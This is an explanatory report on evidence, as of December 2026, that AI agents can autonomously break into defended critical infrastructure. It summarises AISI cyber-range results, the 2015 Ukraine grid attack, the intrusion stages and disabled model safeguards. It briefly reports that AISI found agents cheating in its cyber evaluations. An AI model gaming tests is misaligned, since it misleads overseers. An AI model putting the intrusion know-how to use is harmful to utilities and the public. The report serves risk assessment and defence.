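# Have AI systems shown they can reliably break into defended critical infrastructure on their own? The evidence as of December 2026

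## The claim, its terms and what would count as proof

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as electricity, water and health care. Human attackers have been breaking into the computer networks these services depend on for years, and a few times the attacks have had physical effects. A newer claim is that an AI agent, given only a goal, can repeatedly break into and take control of working, defended sites without human help. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses the next step.

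The public evidence as of early December 2026 does not show that AI systems can reliably break into defended critical infrastructure on their own. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, but no security team was watching the network. At a real water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an attacker's AI model found the gateway to the industrial equipment, but its password attempts failed, according to *AI in the Breach* by the industrial security company Dragos.

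### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion into an infrastructure site passes through five stages. First, the attacker gets into the company's information technology (IT), the office systems that handle email, accounts and databases. Second, the attacker moves through the IT network, collecting passwords and permissions. Third, the attacker crosses into operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Fourth, the attacker takes control of the process, either through SCADA, the software operators use to monitor and control equipment, or through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that drive pumps and valves directly. Finally, the attacker causes a physical effect, such as opening a breaker or stopping a pump.

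Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published a model of this path in 2015, the Industrial Control System (ICS) Cyber Kill Chain. Stage 1 ends with a successful breach of the control systems. In Stage 2, the attackers develop an attack for that installation, test it, deliver it and carry it out. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) classes a completed Stage 1 as an intrusion and reserves the term "ICS attack" for Stage 2. An AI model that has taken over an office network has therefore completed at most part of Stage 1.

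Some features of industrial sites make the later stages of an attack easier there than on office networks. Power Magazine points out that many utility control systems date from before cybersecurity was a primary concern. The annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, describes old systems in energy and other critical sectors that were never meant to be connected to the internet. Operators may be unable to patch such equipment or run modern security controls on it.

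Other features make the later stages of an attack harder. Once inside, an attacker may find it simple to send a command to a valve, but working out which valves to move, in what order and with what result takes knowledge of that plant. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut the process down when pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range, so an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage has to defeat those as well. Disruption may also be easier to reverse than data theft, because staff can often operate equipment by hand and may be able to close a breaker the same afternoon an intruder opens it.

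### The attack on Ukrainian power distributors in 2015

The attack that cut power to parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015 went through all five stages, and two public documents describe it in detail. One is an analysis by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's body for sharing information on threats. The other is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial systems. The alert is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

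SANS and E-ISAC date the operation from March to December 2015. The attackers got in by emailing office staff infected Word and Excel attachments. They relied on recipients to click through a prompt and exploited no software flaw at this point. They appear to have been inside for more than six months before the outage. In that time they harvested passwords, broke into the servers that control who can log in, and switched to genuine accounts so that they could pass for employees. They needed no special tool to cross into OT, because the stolen passwords worked on the companies' own remote-access connections from the office network to the control network. Those connections apparently didn't require a second login factor.

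Controlling the process took more preparation. The attackers hit three regional distribution companies, each with a different system for managing its grid, so they had to learn three sets of operator screens. They also wrote malicious firmware (the built-in software of a device) for the converters that pass commands to substations. SANS and E-ISAC assess with high confidence that the attackers tested their capabilities beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The two organisations judge that the attackers' greatest strength was their ability to carry out this long reconnaissance and then a synchronised attack on several sites, more than their choice of tools.

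In the final stage, the attackers struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, locked operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers. According to ICS-CERT, "multiple external humans" operated the breakers remotely. The malware on the networks helped with access and slowed the recovery, but it could not have caused the outage by itself. About 225,000 customers lost power. One company alone reported 30 affected substations, so the usual count of 27 is probably too low, as SANS and E-ISAC themselves suspected. Staff switched to manual operation and restored service within hours, though two months later all three companies were still running their grids under constraints.

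The networks they attacked were not well guarded. SANS and E-ISAC, relying on press accounts, saw no sign that anyone continually monitored the control networks for intruders. ICS-CERT also learned of three other organisations that the attackers had entered without affecting operations. The best-documented grid attack by humans is therefore weak evidence about closely watched sites, and even in this case the attackers' success rate is unknown.

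### End-to-end, autonomous, reliable, defended

An intrusion is end-to-end when the attacker completes every stage from outside the network to the final goal, with none done in advance by people. Many tests leave out part of this. Some start from assumed compromise, with the attacker already inside the network. Others contain a planted attack path, a route to the goal that the test's builders put there on purpose. Leaving out a stage can raise the success rate considerably. If an agent succeeds at each of five stages 90% of the time, and success at one stage doesn't affect the next, it will complete all five in about 59% of attempts (0.9^5).

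An intrusion is autonomous if no human makes a decision between setting the goal and getting the result. A person may choose the target and write the instructions. If someone reviews the findings partway through and approves the move into the control network, the intrusion is semi-autonomous, however much of the work the AI system did. Official language is often looser. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release, warns of "AI-powered" attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, a term that covers anything from a better-written phishing email to a fully automated break-in.

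A reliable system succeeds in a known, high share of attempts against a given kind of target. How high that share must be depends on the use. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts espionage with attacks in wartime. The thieves who took US government personnel files in 2015 needed to succeed only once, and the timing didn't matter. A military planner needs an effect that is predictable, arrives on time and can be repeated. The paper cites a US defence advisory board's view that nobody can store cyber weapons with confidence that they will work when needed. Criminal groups, like spies, can tolerate many failures. If attempts cost little and there are plenty of targets, a success rate of one in fifty may be profitable. A system with a low success rate can therefore still be dangerous, but it is not reliable.

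"Defended" also needs grading, so this report sorts targets into undefended, hardened and actively defended. An undefended target has few protections. The simulated networks that AISI used in April 2026 were undefended. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, they lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A hardened target has strong settings and automatic protection. Zero Energy, the network that the two OpenAI models took over, was hardened. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists automatic protection on its computers but no security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors a network and responds to alarms. An actively defended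 target has people or systems that watch for an attack and respond while it is happening.

Not all real sites are at the top of this scale. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. An AI system might therefore do serious damage at a poorly protected utility while the claim about defended sites remained unproven.

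### Which services count as critical infrastructure

Each government draws up its own list of critical infrastructure, and the lists differ slightly. Nearly all include energy and water. The United States also lists government services and facilities, and Britain lists government. Cybersecurity laws may cover a different set of services. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT.

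The answer can depend on which list of critical infrastructure is used. In late 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it "AI-enabled", and some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. This was an attack on critical infrastructure if the list includes government, but not if it covers only utilities, transport and hospitals. A health portal is also hard to classify, since some readers will group it with hospitals and others with ordinary websites.

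In a benefits agency, which has no operational technology (OT) such as pumps or breakers, the equivalent of the control room is the system that decides and issues payments. An intruder who can only read the agency's email has not reached that system, just as an intruder in a power company's accounts department has not reached the grid.

### Six conditions of proof

Evidence that settled the claim would have to meet six conditions:

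1. Entry from outside. The AI system starts with no more access than a stranger has and finds its own way in.
2. Control of the system that runs the service, such as the SCADA software at a utility or the payment system at a benefits agency.
3. No human decision on the way, from the setting of the goal to the result.
4. Active defence. People or systems watch the network and respond during the attack.
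5. A real operator, with its own staff, customers and accumulated equipment.
6. A known number of attempts and successes.

Tests are best at showing which decisions humans made and how often an agent succeeded, because the testers record every command and know how many runs they started. They can also add active defence by putting a SOC team on the simulated network, and they can start the agent outside it. Even then, entry is only partly realistic. The NCSC's review, in ITPro's summary, traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and a simulation without real users gives an agent little chance to deceive anyone. Set-up errors can also make entry less realistic. A misconfiguration put the models in Zero Energy further inside than AISI intended, which amounted to assumed compromise, as the researchers acknowledge in a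 passage quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

A test can meet the condition of control over the running system only in part. A laboratory can install real PLCs and let an agent try to command them, but no town depends on the water. No simulation can provide a real operator. In principle, a utility could authorise an AI system to attack its live plant, but it would have strong reasons to stop the exercise before anything tripped. In practice, evidence of the full sequence at a working site, through to the physical effect, will have to come from real incidents.

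Incidents have the opposite weakness, because investigators see only the damage and some of the traces, and must work out from these which steps a person chose and which the AI system chose. Failed attempts often go unreported or unnoticed, so the total number of attempts is unknown. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, but the number of attempts can't be worked out from that figure. A single incident could show that an autonomous attack on a defended site is possible, but showing that such attacks are reliable would take a series of incidents with unusually full records, or incidents and tests that agree closely enough for the success rates measured in tests to apply to real attacks.

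AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards (their refusals and misuse filters) disabled, so the results measure what the models are able to do. A customer using the released product would first have to get past those safeguards.

### The official reading of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by international experts published in February 2026, states, "Fully autonomous end-to-end attacks, however, have not been reported." This statement covers attacks on all kinds of targets, including infrastructure. It concerns only reported attacks, so it would still be true if an attack had gone undetected or a victim had kept one quiet.

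The same passage also contains the stronger claim that AI systems cannot yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The experts attributed this to agents' inability to reliably execute long sequences of steps. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. In the most automated real case then known, from November 2025, an AI developer estimated that 80–90% of the effort was automated, with people stepping in at critical decision points. Most evaluations at the time tested isolated skills, so the experts had little direct evidence on complete attacks.

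That explanation has held up less well than the statement about infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that the newer of the two OpenAI models completed Zero Energy in every run, working for a median of 15.4 hours, so the length of the sequence alone no longer looks like the obstacle. After examining the Monterrey intrusion of early 2026, Dragos gave an assessment of industrial sites similar to the experts'. Its investigators had not observed attackers using AI to compromise infrastructure autonomously.

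## Tests on simulated networks with no defenders

AISI has measured how far AI agents get through a long attack on each of two simulated networks. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, and Cooling Tower imitates a site with industrial controls. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to complete both. Neither network had defenders, and the agent began each run with access to the network.

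### How AISI builds and scores a range

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Before it built ranges, AISI relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark because a program can check the string, but they bear little resemblance to a company's network. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described the usual challenge as a handful of Linux machines that are all visible to one another, with few false trails and no realistic monitoring.

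A range is larger and has internal barriers. AISI runs many virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on its own powerful servers, so it can include operating systems other than Linux and put firewalls between parts of the network. The designers also plan the weaknesses so that they connect. In Ghanem's example, a document on one machine leaks information about the layout of another part of the network.

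The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate sections. Its builders planted a 32-step path through it, with nine milestones from first reconnaissance to full takeover, according to a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The agent starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path.

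The planted path guarantees that there is a route to the goal, which a real attacker can't assume. It also lets the testers give partial credit for each step the agent completes, because they know which steps lead to the goal.

Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. AISI usually gives a model ten runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a separate AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), reports that the testers told the agent whether it had finished the whole task but gave it no sign of partial progress. A real intruder would have to work out alone whether it had finished, though on most networks this would be obvious.

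### Seven models from August 2024 to February 2026

For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI researchers ran seven models on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. No model finished. The best single run reached step 22, which is 69% of the steps, but the researchers put the work done at about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. The remaining ten steps therefore held more than half of the work. (AISI's later posts raise the estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.)

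Scores also rose with the number of tokens used in each run, and every tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. The researchers saw no levelling-off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill. For Opus 4.6, a 59% improvement on 9.8 steps gives 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model at the larger budget.

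More computing alone would have been a slow way to finish the range. At about six extra steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to average all 32 steps, assuming the trend held that far. A run at the 100-million limit already cost about $85. Better models brought faster progress, partly because they also make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a low limit can therefore understate the newest models' abilities the most.

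Results on Cooling Tower were much weaker. It has only seven steps, and the most recent models tested averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of them, with a best run of three. They were still the first models to complete any of its steps reliably.

### The first complete runs

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a later version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

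Ten runs give only a rough success rate. But in an attack with many steps, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, which helps explain how the score could double between two versions of one model. If all 32 steps were equally hard and success at one didn't affect the next, a model would need a success rate of about 96% at each step to finish 3 times in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 times in 10.

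The Decoder, citing AISI's first results, reported 2 completions in 10 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's more recent post, from May, gives 3 in 10 and does not explain the change. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder describes the May chart as showing a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

More models finished The Last Ones over the summer. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) updated their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in August. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had finished the simulation. The two best, which the assessment does not name, finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it once.

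| Model | Result published | The Last Ones: runs completed | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: runs completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 | None | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | None | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | None | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 | AISI |
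| Strongest US models | July–August 2026 | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 | Not given | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July–August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | Not given | UK AISI and CAISI |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, despite being weaker at writing exploits than the strongest models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that let it run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. An agent can apparently finish The Last Ones without the most advanced exploit-writing skill, as long as it keeps finding and combining the weaknesses that the builders left.

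AISI has since moved to harder ranges, but results from elsewhere suggest that models kept improving on long attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports average success rates on the company's multi-stage scenarios of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

The scores themselves may be unreliable. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a fault in the test set-up could get credit for a step it would not manage on a real network. AISI and CAISI published the summer results two days after the announcement, so AISI evidently still considered range scores usable.

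### What completing Cooling Tower involved

The early failures on Cooling Tower provided little evidence about the models' industrial skills. Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the range in April, and so did GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that the April result did not necessarily show that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking operational technology, since it had failed before it could be tested on that.

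The newer checkpoint completed all seven steps in three runs, so it got through both the IT and industrial parts in one continuous attack. AISI's May post gives the score but doesn't describe the industrial steps, how the model worked out what the controllers did, or what effect the attack finally had on the simulated process. In a talk more than a year earlier, Ghanem said in general terms that the builders of a range might test attacks on OT by emulating controller hardware and checking whether the agent can affect it. If AISI built Cooling Tower this way, success means that the agent affected an emulated controller in the intended way.

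This is some way short of causing damage at a working plant. The attackers in Ukraine had to learn three different grid-management systems, whereas the agent faced one, designed to be solvable in seven steps. AISI mentions neither a separate safety system that would have shut down the process nor operators who could have taken over by hand. The result is good evidence that a model can move from office computers to industrial ones when a route exists, but weak evidence about the plant-specific knowledge that a lasting physical effect requires.

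### How quickly the scores are rising

Because AISI has only two ranges, it calculates the rate of progress from a larger set of narrow, self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

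In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

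Several choices in the method make these figures uncertain:

- AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, which holds scores down. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon at all.
- Human experts had been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the rest rely on estimates.
- Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the best models had reached the edge of what the set can measure.

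The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from software tests by METR, a research non-profit.

The narrow tasks are easier than a whole attack. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks in every attempt, but its newer checkpoint failed The Last Ones in 4 of 10 runs with 40 times as many tokens. This may be partly because The Last Ones is longer, and probably also because an agent on a range has to find the next problem for itself and remember what it learned on machines it visited hours before. The doubling times therefore show how fast the component skills are improving, but they can't be used to forecast successful attacks on real sites. AISI similarly wrote in the May post that the evidence did not show how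 these capabilities would translate against defended, real-world systems.

### The gap to open-weight models

A developer can monitor customers and block misuse if it keeps private its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once it publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. How soon attackers can use a capability seen in a test therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match the best private ones.

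AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower end comes from the narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

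GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer plan over a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a full run cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 arrived weeks later and fits the same estimate. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It first completed The Last Ones only about three months after Mythos Preview did, but one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of a shorter delay. AISI and CAISI tested the private US models with their safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot has since released its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By December the NCSC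 put the gap at four to six months, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, and expected that open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra could appear during 2027.

### The results and the six conditions

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower meet two of the six conditions well. No human made a decision between setting the goal and getting the result, and AISI published the number of attempts along with the successes. The highest success rates were 7 in 10 on the office network and 3 in 10 on the industrial one, and each rate applies to a single small network.

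The tests only partly meet the condition of control over the system that runs the service. The Last Ones ends at a database and has no industrial process to control, while Cooling Tower includes a simulated one. Neither range belongs to a real operator, and neither tests entry from outside, because Ghanem and his colleagues chose to assume that the attacker had just gained access. In April, AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems that the attacker has already entered.

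The simulated networks had no active defence or defensive tooling. The model was not penalised for triggering alarms, so it could search noisily and repeat failed attempts, using up only tokens. On a monitored network, the same behaviour might get it locked out within minutes. Ghanem said in his talk that the first thing he would want to check was probably a model's ability to avoid being caught by monitoring. The token limit, by contrast, makes the results understate what an attacker could achieve, since scores were still rising at 100 million tokens and an attacker could use more. But a larger token budget would not help once a security team had removed the model from the network.

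*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, concludes that useful assessments now probably need active defenders, because AI systems have become too capable for simpler tests. Tests with defenders cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI had announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, and the hardened Zero Energy range, which has no planted path, was a partial step towards such tests.

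## Tests on simulated networks with security controls or active defenders

In April 2026 AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. The institute then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all 12 runs. The network was hardened, but nobody monitored it during the attacks. There is much less public evidence on networks where a defender responds.

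### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy represents the IT network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company as its name suggests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

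The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing the accounts on a network and what each account may do. A forest is its outermost boundary. An administrator in one forest has no automatic power in another, so an intruder who took over the corporate forest would still need a way into the research forest.

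Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, which keeps those passwords off everyday machines where malware might steal them. Computers on the network sign or encrypt the traffic between them, so an intruder can't easily alter messages or pose as another machine. Accounts use a central login (single sign-on), and the range also runs endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on each computer and blocks it.

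Each run began on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's domains. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and show it had done so by recovering the password hash (a scrambled version of the password) of the domain's built-in Administrator account. The testers gave the model this objective and nothing else.

The biggest change from The Last Ones is that the builders planted no route to the goal, so the model, like a real attacker, could not assume that one existed. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning the designers worked out how attackers were likely to proceed and chose protections accordingly. Experts then reviewed the design.

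### Two models solved it in every completed run

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some headlines used those figures, but the median run took almost three times as long. It used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fit within AISI's 100 million token limit for The Last Ones.

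The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of 12 successes in a row. The result is better than any published score on The Last Ones, an easier network where the best model finished 7 runs in 10. AISI says it can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is. As Thesis9 points out, some news coverage compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months AISI took to build it. That comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

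GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less conclusive than the other two results. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A single range tends to produce all-or-nothing scores. If every route to the goal includes one step that a model can't manage, the model will fail every time, and a slightly better model that can manage it may succeed every time. We therefore can't infer how large the underlying improvement was from the change between July's model, which never succeeded, and September's, which succeeded in 11 out of 11 attempts.

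AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

AISI also says the two Astra models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different systems. They used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating system internals, and built or repaired their own tools.

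### Conditions that made the attack easier

The absence of any security team, human or AI, probably helped the models most. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have given a security team more than five hours to notice something odd and disconnect the attacking machine, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run would have given nearly two days. Trial and error on live services often leaves traces, such as failed logins and malformed requests, which an analyst could investigate. The models succeeded with endpoint protection running, but that is a different obstacle from a person who follows up an unusual login.

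A misconfigured router also gave the models a head start by letting them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but this was in effect assumed compromise. Real networks contain configuration errors that attackers could exploit too, but this one let the models bypass the outer layer of defence, so the results can't show how often they would have got through it.

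AISI turned off Windows' virtualisation-based security, which includes Credential Guard, because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory, where even an intruder with administrator rights can't normally read them. Without it, an attacker who has taken over one machine can more easily steal passwords for the next. How much this helped the models depends on whether their attacks relied on stealing secrets from memory.

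The other two conditions are probably less important. The systems ran software patches from before September 2026, so flaws that manufacturers fixed later would have remained open, but many real organisations are at least a few months behind with some of their patches. The goal was also narrow, since the models did not have to find and copy the research data, keep their access for weeks or stop anything from working. An administrator account would make all of these easier, but an attacker who wanted to cause lasting damage would still need to take further steps.

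AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test overstates what an ordinary customer could do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity work. A version with fewer refusals is meant only for approved security users. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

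### Conditions that held the models back

The models were at a disadvantage because AISI switched off internet access, so they could not download tools or look up documentation. Better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work), a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every run but might have finished faster, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded at least once. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, which may matter more to a real intrusion team than full autonomy does.

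Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. It has no real users and none of the leftovers that build up over years, such as forgotten servers or former employees' accounts. The models had less to search through, but they also had fewer weaknesses to find and no staff to deceive. Most companies now rely on cloud services for logins and security, which an attacker would also have to deal with.

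### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It believes the models can probably do more than they did on the range, partly because of the experimental behaviour it observed. In NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh takes the result just as seriously and says that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he still cautions against reading it as proof about every hardened organisation or about capable security teams.

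These statements are compatible, because AISI is describing the models and Haigh is describing the organisations they might attack. A model may well be capable of more than it has shown, and a well-run security team may still stop it. Zero Energy had no such team, so its results don't show whether one would.

Haigh also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured rate, but the test gives it reasonable support. A model that can take over a network as well protected as Zero Energy from the inside could probably also take over a poorly protected utility's office network once it had a foothold there, especially if nobody was watching for alarms.

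### Irregular's tests on real software and hardware

Zero Energy shows that a model can repeatedly beat one hardened network, but not how many other targets it could beat. FrontierCyber, a test suite built by the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of this because it contains many targets. They are real software and hardware, and the model has to find a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about.

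Irregular sorts the challenges by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except Elite, where neither model solved any:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The labels do not closely match how difficult the challenges are for the models. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on everything below Elite. Still, the zeros in the last row suggest that some real products are still too difficult for both models.

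These scores seem inconsistent with Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. One reason for the difference is that an attacker on a network can try many services, and a single weak one may be enough to get in. A FrontierCyber challenge sets the target in advance, and the model fails if it can't break that product. A model that can break into only a minority of well-made products may therefore still find a way through a network that runs many of them. But a network that runs a small, carefully chosen set of products with few known weaknesses might keep the same model out every time.

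The other reason is that Zero Energy's 100% comes from repeated attempts on one network, whereas the FrontierCyber percentages cover many different targets. Because infrastructure sites differ, a success rate across many targets is more useful for judging defended infrastructure in general. Nobody has published such a figure for whole networks as well protected as Zero Energy. It would require tests on dozens of different hardened ranges, each of which might take months to build.

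Irregular also runs a set of 22 smaller tasks in network attack, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once in several attempts. Because this score combines all three skills and does not show how often the model solved each task, it is weak evidence about how reliably the model could stay hidden from a security team, the ability that Zero Energy did not test.

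### An automated defender that responds during the attack

AI systems can also defend a network. They can change the network during an attack, whereas endpoint protection mostly blocks activity it recognises as malicious. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes tests in which the company's automated defender closed ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) and rewrote rules during attacks. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%. In several configurations that the company calls "military-grade", the defender prevented every attack.

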